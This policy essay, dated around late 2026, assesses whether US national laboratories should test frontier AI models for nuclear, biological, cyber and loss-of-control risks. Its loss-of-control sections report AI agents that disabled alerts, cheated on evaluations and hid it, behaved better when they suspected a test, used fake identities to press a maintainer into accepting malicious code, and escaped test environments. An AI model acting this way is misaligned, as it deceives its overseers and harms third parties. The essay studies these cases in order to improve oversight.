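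Buchanan and Collins want the government and companies to work together as they did on the American railroads of the 19th century, rather than have the government control AI as it controlled nuclear weapons. Private companies mostly planned and built the railroads, while the government handled laws and permits and set safety rules for things like air brakes and the couplings between cars. Buchanan and Collins want safety testing to remain voluntary, but their comparison, though a good one, supports a tougher policy. Congress made air brakes and automatic couplers compulsory in 1893, after thousands of railroad workers had died or lost fingers and hands.

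They expect "constant renegotiation" between the two sides, and events in 2026 have shown how uncomfortable that can be. In June, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers approved by the administration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). OpenAI believed the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, and said such a process should not become the long-term default. Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken two new models offline to comply with an order barring foreign nationals from using them.

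Officials may have been right to be cautious, since Anthropic had warned about what one of its models could do to computer networks. But any company that lends a model to a government laboratory now has to consider that the results could delay the model's sale. A contract can specify who receives the results and how soon, and can let the company see and answer the evidence before other agencies act, though it cannot take away the president's powers. Without such terms, companies would have good reason to show the laboratory as little as possible, and to show it late.

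## What could a national laboratory test that companies cannot test alone?

An AI company can run most tests on its own models as well as any government laboratory could, because it has the computers and the engineers who trained the model, and it can hire virologists or hackers. A national laboratory has an advantage when a test needs something a company cannot buy, such as classified knowledge of nuclear weapons. That advantage is clear for nuclear weapons, smaller for biology and chemistry, promising but mostly unproven for attacks on power grids, and least clear for tests of whether people could lose control of an AI system.

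### Nuclear weapons

A company that asks its model to design a nuclear warhead has nobody who can check the answer. A fluent answer might contain a mistake that only a weapons designer would notice, or a correct detail that the government keeps secret. Hiring a retired designer would not help much, because the designer could not legally tell an employer without clearance which answers were right. The Atomic Energy Act also covers weapons design data no matter who produces them, so persistent testing could leave a company with secret material on ordinary computers.

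The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, heard much the same from nuclear security experts, who said that progress on nuclear risk is difficult without highly classified information. The Forum suggests avoiding this problem by studying earlier steps, such as the theft of nuclear material or a break-in at a nuclear site's computer network. Companies can test much of this themselves, which leaves weapons design to the government. According to *AI*, a Department of Energy web page on its national security work, the department leads federal testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk through NNSA, but only coordinates the work of several agencies on chemical and biological threats.

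### A classified evaluation, step by step

The testers first choose a threat by describing who might misuse the model, what those people already know and own, and which step they need help with. For nuclear weapons, the threat might be a few engineers working for a government that has no weapons program. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends defining the threat before choosing what to measure, because help that matters to a lone amateur may be worthless to a state-funded team.

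Experts with clearances then write questions about that step, with a marking key. Another expert answers the questions without seeing the key, and the team rewrites or drops any question on which the experts disagree. The questions can be as sensitive as the answers, since a list of what American designers find difficult would help a foreign designer. The model therefore has to run on a classified computer, as OpenAI's does on Venado.

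Testing the model alone on the questions is quick and cheap. If it does well, the testers randomly assign volunteers to work with or without it, give both groups the same time and public reference material, and compare their results. For a nuclear weapon, the task would be a design exercise on paper.

The right volunteers would be hard to find. They should have technical training but know nothing about warheads, yet they would still need clearances, because a good enough answer would be classified as soon as someone wrote it down. New laboratory staff from other fields are probably the best candidates, though they may be more capable than the people in the threat scenario.

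Two graders mark each answer separately, without knowing which group it came from, and a third settles any large disagreement. The testers then write several reports. The government gets the full results, the company's cleared staff get what they need to fix the problem, and everyone else at the company gets unclassified advice, such as a list of topics the model should not help with. This list is hard to write because it must be specific enough to use without revealing classified information.

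### How much did the model help?

Suppose 80 volunteers take part, 40 with the model and 40 without it. (All the figures are invented.) Ten people complete the task without the model, or 25 percent, compared with 18 who complete it with the model, or 45 percent. The increase, which researchers call "uplift", is 20 percentage points.

Another 80 volunteers would produce somewhat different numbers. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance from one such trial to the next. For success rates p₁ and p₂, with n people in each group, it is:

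√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[0.45 × 0.55/40 + 0.25 × 0.75/40] ≈ 0.104

The standard error is about 10.4 percentage points. The usual 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from just below zero to about 40 points. The trial is therefore consistent with a model that more than doubles people's chances and, just barely, with one that has no effect. The company could truthfully say that the test found no statistically significant effect, even while an official truthfully cited the best estimate of 20 points.

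With 160 people in each group and the same success rates, the standard error would halve and the interval would run from about 10 to 30 points. Doubling the precision therefore takes four times as many volunteers, which is a serious problem when each needs a clearance.

Harder tasks are more realistic but produce fewer successes to count. Suppose three of 40 people succeed with the model and nobody succeeds without it. If those three would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put all of them in the model group 12 percent of the time. A statistician would call that result inconclusive, but an official might reasonably worry about three more people who could do something very dangerous. Before the trial, the laboratory and its sponsor should agree on how large a difference in success rates would justify a warning, and how much uncertainty they would accept.

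### What NNSA and Anthropic did

NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Neither side disclosed the findings, so outsiders don't know whether the model was dangerous.

More is publicly known about the next stage. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does.

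Anthropic wanted to protect its users' privacy, and NNSA had to protect its secrets, so they tested the classifier on made-up prompts. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2 percent correctly.

These results are good, but the mix of prompts was unusual. All the errors were harmful prompts that the classifier missed, so the percentages imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful and only roughly 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless prompts would still flag none of those 80 about one time in eleven.

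Almost every conversation on a public service is harmless, so even a classifier with a low error rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. If one conversation in 100,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the others, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. After Anthropic started using the classifier, it found false alarms, including conversations about news from the Middle East. A tool that reviews several flagged conversations together recognized these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no error rates for real conversations.

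Even so, this is the strongest public example of a test that a company could not have done alone, because Anthropic could build a classifier but could not have written the list. The whole industry can also use the same list, and Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum.

### Biology and chemistry

Secrets matter less in biology, where much of the relevant knowledge is published and beginners mainly lack practical skill. Companies already run large tests of their own. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. On a problem about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for the earlier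 Opus 5.5. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Written tests like this may exaggerate what a beginner could do in practice. Scale AI and several research partners found that non-experts with AI outperformed trained experts on several computer-based biology benchmarks. But in a larger randomized trial where beginners did the work by hand, mid-2025 AI models helped them less than many experts had predicted, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*. Testing whether a model makes real attacks easier therefore requires some trials in a working laboratory.

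Los Alamos and OpenAI ran a small experiment in which ten Los Alamos employees with no experience of laboratory biology tried to make *E. coli* produce a precursor of insulin, a common procedure that takes about three days. Romero-Severson and colleagues chose it as a safe stand-in for work that might interest an attacker. Five of the employees, picked at random, could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, while the other five had only the internet. OpenAI supplied the models and explained how they worked. Los Alamos designed the experiment and paid for it from its internal research program, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025).

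| | Internet only | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Completed day two | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 2 or 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The figure is uncertain because the paper describes one extra success in the internet-only group on the second attempt but gives the total as three.

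On the first attempt, the gap was 40 points, twice as large as in the invented trial, but with only ten people it is very weak evidence that o1 helped. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have succeeded anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26 percent of the time. An expert also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the results harder to interpret. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy. A trial cannot show much uplift if most people can succeed without the model.

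The observations of the volunteers are more useful than the score. In early sessions, the volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but some users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Written questions alone probably wouldn't have revealed either problem.

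Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies should stop aiming for statistical significance, because people and their results vary too much. This seems too pessimistic, since the larger trial showed that formal experiments with beginners are possible. A government that wanted to delay a model's release would need better evidence than ten volunteers could provide, and would need it sooner. When the pilot's results came out in December 2025, o1 was about a year old and OpenAI had already released stronger models.

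A national laboratory's advantage is probably greater for the most dangerous agents, because few companies have the facilities or legal permission to handle them. Livermore's Forensic Science Center, for example, is one of the few American laboratories that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons trusts to analyze samples. The government also knows what worked in its past weapons programs, and much of that is still classified. But the Army holds a lot of this knowledge, so a laboratory under Commerce or Energy would need the Army to share it.

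### Power grids and industrial systems

A national laboratory can test whether an AI model could hack a power grid by letting it attack a copy built with real generators, switches and control computers, since testing on a working grid would be unsafe. Idaho National Laboratory did something similar with human attackers in 2007, when its staff wrecked a large diesel generator by sending commands to its controls. An AI company could buy some of this equipment, which is expensive but not secret. The laboratory would still have staff who know how utilities run such equipment, and access to intelligence on how foreign hackers have attacked it.

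Secret knowledge could also make cyber tests more demanding. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that someone had asked his company for a version of a popular benchmark with serious, unpublished software flaws (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). To do that responsibly, he would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, competing with bids from Russia and North Korea. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before the test started. One AI company had the cheaper idea of letting its model look for new flaws on the open internet. A government laboratory could use flaws that intelligence agencies already know about, though any test that revealed them to a model would need very tight security.

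No national laboratory appears to have published a test of whether a frontier model could attack a power grid. Livermore's Mjölnir testbed, which opened in April 2026, measures how easily an attacker could manipulate a model or make it leak information, according to FedScoop. A utility could use Mjölnir to choose the safer of two AI systems for its control room, but not to learn whether either could black out a city. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so companies may soon have more reason to want such tests.

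The laboratories have many people who could help design these tests. More than 1,000 scientists took part in the nine-laboratory event that Energy Secretary Wright visited in early 2025, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Nearly 250 of them met at Los Alamos, including almost 50 from Sandia, which is not among the nine listed. Russell Bent, a Los Alamos mathematician who studies the reliability of power grids, asked a model to write code for simulating natural gas pipelines. He could compare the result with his own earlier work, and he thought the model had done a good job, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025).

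The event showed that the laboratories can gather hundreds of specialists in a day, each with problems whose answers they can judge. A company would find that hard to match, especially in fields where most of the experts work for the government. However, the event was not a safety test, and it had no control group.

### Loss of human control

Operators lose control of an AI system when it does something they don't want and they cannot stop or correct it. Weapons physicists have no special insight into this danger. The companies know much more, because they can watch a model during training and see how it behaves with millions of users.

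OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company gives each new model a fixed set of tests, monitors models during training and at work, and uses AI agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. Monitoring caught an agent that had disabled security alerts because it misread a user's request not to send Slack messages. The searches found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task and others that invented records to replace lost ones. A national laboratory could run the same tests and searches, but it would see the monitoring data only if OpenAI shared them.

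A government tester can compare several companies' models and publish what it finds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each and checked for cheating. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five cheated, for example by looking up answers online or probing the software that ran the test. More capable models were no more likely to cheat. When AISI questioned the models afterward, they admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

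Comparisons like this are a good argument for public testing in general, but AISI made them without a nuclear weapons laboratory. The case for a national laboratory depends mostly on whether it could run such tests more realistically or more safely than an ordinary government office.

### Models that suspect a test

Testing for misbehavior is getting harder because models often recognize tests and may then behave differently. OpenAI compared how well six of its models respected warnings in a test with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. The models wrote that they were probably being tested in 57 to 84 percent of test cases but only 5 to 24 percent of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

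Surprisingly, all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Some had apparently misunderstood the test's purpose. Models respected the warning 61 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that they should, but 23 percent of the time when they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick. The researchers could only roughly match test cases with real ones. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them.

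Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 showed the opposite effect in a small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting but improper shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34 percent of attempts. The rate fell to 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it "very tentative".

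Test awareness may make a model look better or worse than it is, depending on the model and the task, so a laboratory cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a few points. Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company did not estimate how this changed the model's behavior. Monitoring models may not solve this problem either. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) says that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

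Scientists at the weapons laboratories already use frontier models in their research, so the laboratories could check whether a model behaves differently in tests than it does in ordinary work. OpenAI and Anthropic can do the same with their own models on a much larger scale, but an outside tester would need unusual access.

### Tests that reached real people

In late July 2026, AISI was running a routine cybersecurity test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It ran the test 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

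In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the people who maintained the project, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone objected, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. One agent left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI noticed only when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. It then stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

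AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, whereas OpenAI's agents had escaped from a sealed environment earlier that month. AISI had also switched off the companies' usual safeguards against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that there was no legitimate way to solve the task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake is only part of the explanation.

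Companies have had similar accidents. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had reached the internet from another organization's test environment and broken into real systems, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic blamed badly configured environments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the count had reached four by September and that Meta had also disclosed an incident. Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents five days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to Tech Policy Press.

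Three runs in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, compared with one in twelve at AISI. The rates are not directly comparable because the models and tasks differed, but AISI's open internet connection and flawed instructions probably explain a good part of the gap. Much of the danger seems to depend on how testers set up the test.

### Would an isolated site help?

These incidents are a good argument for running the riskiest tests on air-gapped networks. An agent on such a network could not have contacted a software maintainer or broken into Hugging Face. Testers could copy the tools it needed onto the network beforehand. The weapons laboratories work on closed networks every day, and few other institutions have as much practice.

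AISI has tried the less drastic solution of pausing its riskiest cyber tests, then tightening its controls on internet access, monitoring tests as they run and reconsidering how it designs them. By October 1 it was ready to resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

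This is cheaper than a closed site and keeps the tests more realistic, so it probably suits most evaluations. But it relies on people configuring software correctly, and Anthropic's accidents happened because someone had not. For an agent that can find new security flaws by itself, physically disconnecting the network is safer than relying on even well-written software rules.

However, isolation might make models more likely to notice that they are being tested. A closed network needs a simulated internet with simulated people, and OpenAI reports that models are getting better at noticing inconsistencies in artificial environments. The simulation would therefore have to become more convincing with each new model.

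Isolation would also make a model's behavior harder to interpret. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, put Mythos 5 into simulated copies of AISI's test. The model often decided that its human targets were part of the simulation, and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. On an isolated site, the targets really would be simulated, so the same excuse would be true and a bad motive would be harder to spot. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such attacks as important evidence of a problem even when the model says it is in a simulation. They found similar behavior in models from other companies.

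A closed network also doesn't fix faulty tests. Agents can cheat inside it, and a task with wrong instructions will produce a misleading score wherever it runs. During AISI's study of cheating, one model responded to an unsolvable task by trying to reach AISI's own evaluation systems through an outside service. A closed network would have removed the outside service, but the evaluation systems would still have been inside the building.

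People also have to carry files in and out, including new models, test results and sometimes code a model has written. The Stuxnet worm reached an isolated uranium enrichment plant in Iran this way, probably on a USB drive. A laboratory would need strict rules about what could leave, and it should be especially wary of running code written by a model on any other network.

The weapons laboratories should keep an AI test network separate from both the internet and their own classified networks. An agent trying to break out of its test environment should not be on the same network as the records of old nuclear tests. A separate building with its own computers would cost more than using part of an existing machine, but the laboratory could much more easily convince companies and the public that the tests were safe.

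## Do existing federal programs already do this work?

Several federal programs do parts of this work. As of December 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models before companies release them. CAISI comes closest to the proposed laboratory, but it is tiny. The National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to need a closer look. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors, and the Energy Department has a very large AI program meant to speed up science.

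### CAISI's history and size

The Biden administration set up CAISI as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and shifted its focus toward national security and foreign AI. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name fits a September 2026 presidential order directing federal officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

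The center has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, lasted four days in April 2026 before the White House asked him to resign. His successor, Chris Fall, left after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director, according to a November Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before. The Institute for Progress puts CAISI's working budget at about $15 million, because CAISI also has a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years.

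That money does not buy many AI experts. The Institute puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. It adds 10 percent for other overhead, then 18 percent for contracts and computing, for a total of about $454,000 (350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18). At that rate, $10 million would support 22 people and $15 million would support 33, though the actual staff may be larger or smaller. The CAISI+ proposal called for 80 to 150 technical staff.

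The administration has asked to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027, enough for about 62 people by the same arithmetic (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, June 2026). The extra money would pay for tests of cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats and for studies of Chinese models. But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs overall from $844 million to $729 million, which might make it harder for CAISI to borrow staff and equipment from the rest of NIST.

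### What CAISI tests

CAISI announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

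NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how CAISI tests frontier models. Companies frequently send it models with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they send comments through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Some of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations covered models that companies had not yet released.

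CAISI's testing already covers a good part of what CAISI+ or NAIL would do. But the announcement doesn't mention access to model weights, so CAISI may not be able to run the deepest tests. The tests are also voluntary, and Meta is not among the five companies whose agreements CAISI has announced.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for reporting the results to the public. CAISI still published some of its work. For example, it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek and found it lacking in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. It also asked for public comment on how to use AI agents securely.

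In June 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted in the Hindustan Times. They also told it to take down the announcement of the May agreements. Testing continued inside the government. The order's last fixed deadline passed in August, but the Associated Press found in November that CAISI still wasn't publishing assessments.

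Keeping some results secret is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help hackers. A blanket halt is harder to defend, because the DeepSeek report was useful to any company deciding whether to install the model, and outsiders could check its methods.

### The NSA's secret benchmark

President Trump signed the new order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2, 2026. Much of it concerns defending government networks against hackers who use AI. It also sets up a review of frontier models, but only for their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

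In the review described in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a "covered frontier model". Agencies test the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests, and the director of the NSA decides whether the model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The model then goes to "trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together. These might be banks or power grid operators that want to find flaws in their own systems before hackers do.

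The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the government may have longer before the public release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump put off signing it after industry objected, and the final order shortened the period, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Thirty days is enough for automated tests, which can run around the clock, but too short for most trials with human volunteers or for a careful study of whether a model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test.

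No developer has to take part, and the order does not authorize a license or permit for releasing a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model or provide new money. The Treasury, for instance, has to lead a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches, but it had not asked Congress for funds for this.

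A companion national security memorandum, which Trump signed on June 5, might matter more to the national laboratories. In it, he directed the secretary of energy, among others, to work with industry on protecting data centers and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this could include joint testing and research. So the Energy Department already has some presidential backing to work with AI companies on security, although a memorandum provides much less than a laboratory with its own staff and budget would.

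The agencies had until August 1 to write the voluntary framework that developers would follow. A White House official told Semafor that they finished on time, and the White House announced the framework on August 3. But it did not release the document, the measures that testers would use or a start date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had seen no details before officials briefed them. CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10.

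Semafor's sources expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way, which would make it familiar to the large companies. A smaller developer that had not attended the briefing would have to decide whether to volunteer without being able to read about the process. Outsiders also cannot tell how much the framework adds to CAISI's earlier work.

### Who checks the NSA?

Under the order, the NSA's director helps set the standard for dangerous hacking ability and also decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that the Defense Department appoint existing federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. Its candidates are centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the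 Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon.

These centers already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the department. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they would have no financial interest in the outcome. Cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The government approves cloud computing services in a similar way, with an outside assessor examining each service before an agency authorizes it. An extra review would take time from a window of only 30 days, but the Federation thinks the delay is manageable.

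The idea falls between enlarging CAISI and founding a new laboratory, and it looks practical for cybersecurity. The assessors would not be fully independent because they already work with the agencies whose judgments they would check, and the NSA itself is part of the Defense Department. The idea also slightly weakens the Federation's case for NAIL, because the Federation passed over the Software Engineering Institute as a defense center but now names it as suitable for evaluating frontier models, at least for hacking.

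The Federation also wants NIST to publish the qualifications for a trusted partner. Hospitals and power companies cannot now find out why a competitor got early access to a model when they did not.

### Auditors chosen by the companies

On September 29, 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pledge. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

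- Each company monitors its models during training and use for problems such as biological, chemical and hacking threats, and prevents them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the monitoring works and fixes any faults.
- An independent outside auditor assesses whether the controls are operating properly.
- A committee of independent board members oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

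The accord had no deadlines until the companies agreed on some with administration officials at a meeting on December 3. Each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will therefore start work up to a month before there are standards to audit against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that they have no deadline for finishing.

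An audit of this kind checks whether a company's controls work as intended, while an evaluation tests what the model can do. Suppose a company monitors for conversations about making pathogens, and its monitor works as designed. The auditor could give it a good report even if the model can describe a dangerous technique that the designers never thought to look for. Someone with expertise in pathogens would have to question the model to discover that.

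Audits are still worth having because a good auditor would look at a company's internal alarms, records and test environments, which an outside laboratory would rarely see. After the July escape, for example, an auditor could have asked why OpenAI took so long to trace the attack on Hugging Face to its own test.

However, the companies choose and pay their auditors. They can also stop using outside evaluators or limit what they see, according to the Associated Press. Ordinary corporations pay their financial auditors too, but the law requires those audits and regulators inspect the auditing firms. In October, California passed a law to set up a process for validating AI auditors, which may eventually provide something similar. The administration has not said how it will check that companies keep their promises.

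The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly and set standards together. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust problems, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. A public body that wrote the standards would reduce that risk, because competitors would have less to agree on. CAISI could write them now if it had the staff.

### The Super Intelligence Force

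The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, is a group of senior officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton chairs it. The other leaders are the Defense Department's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the head of the government's personnel office.

The group has 120 days to consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others and write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, so the report is due around February 1, 2027, a day after the companies' board committees are supposed to have met. Trump has separately asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks.

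The Force can set dates and bring agencies together, but it has no laboratory, and its leaders will need technical advice. CNA reported that at the December 3 meeting, the Force's members and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent AI discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Before officials can responsibly make such an assessment, mathematicians have to study the discoveries and work out which systems they affect. The NSA has many people who can do this for cryptography, but it is less clear whom the Force would ask about an AI agent that had deceived its operators.

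The report could define the role of government testers. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, told the Associated Press that the testers' mission is unclear if the largest companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. A reasonable division would leave routine checks of company controls to the auditors. Government testers would handle work involving secret knowledge, compare companies and check the auditors' work.

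### The Genesis Mission

Of these programs, only the Energy Department's Genesis Mission has funding on the scale of a national laboratory. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) describes it as a $5 billion program. In November 2026 its director, Under Secretary Darío Gil, said that it had received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, with teams in all 50 states. MeriTalk reported that companies and other partners had contributed computing and technology worth $2.5 billion. That is 250 times CAISI's current annual appropriation.

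The mission has also expanded its original list of 26 problems to 33, according to *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026). The subjects include fusion, new materials, space and childhood cancer. Los Alamos and Sandia together lead 13 projects on topics such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals. Teams usually keep the rights to their inventions, which the government may use.

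The mission aims to double the productivity of roughly $1 trillion a year in research spending, by Gil's count. That goal calls for a different attitude to AI than safety testing does. A chemist who asks a model for a better nuclear fuel wants it to be as helpful as possible, and can stop once the answer is good enough. A tester checking whether a model would help build a weapon treats a helpful answer as a sign of danger, and has to keep looking even after a hundred harmless answers.

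NIST joined the mission in August 2026, but the two kinds of work remain separate. NIST will carry out two efforts through its centers for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure, not through CAISI, which has the most experience testing frontier models.

Genesis could still help a testing program a great deal. It has brought AI companies into the laboratories, it is producing standard contracts, and it has computers that testers could share. One percent of its reported $5 billion would be $50 million, five times what CAISI gets in a year. But a testing program funded this way would need a protected budget, because it would depend on managers who are judged on discoveries.

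### The proposed functions compared

| Function of the proposed laboratory | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Test commercial models before release | CAISI, with five companies | Staff, and companies that have not signed |
| Test hacking ability | CAISI and the NSA, with some overlap | Public criteria and an outside check |
| Test knowledge of weapons | NNSA for nuclear; several agencies for biology and chemistry | A large, regular program with published outlines |
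| Check companies' own controls | Auditors hired by the companies | Common standards and government supervision |
| Invent better tests | CAISI and other parts of NIST, on a small scale | Long-term funding |
| Contain risky AI agents | Closed networks at the weapons laboratories, built for other work | A site designed for AI agents |
| Inform the public | CAISI, until June 2026 | Permission to publish |
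| Use AI to speed up science | The Genesis Mission | Nothing that a testing laboratory should supply |

### The case for strengthening what exists

A larger CAISI could do most of the ordinary testing, and sooner than a new laboratory could. CAISI already has agreements with five leading companies and a way to bring in experts from other agencies, and it has completed more than 40 evaluations. A new laboratory would have to build up all of this itself.

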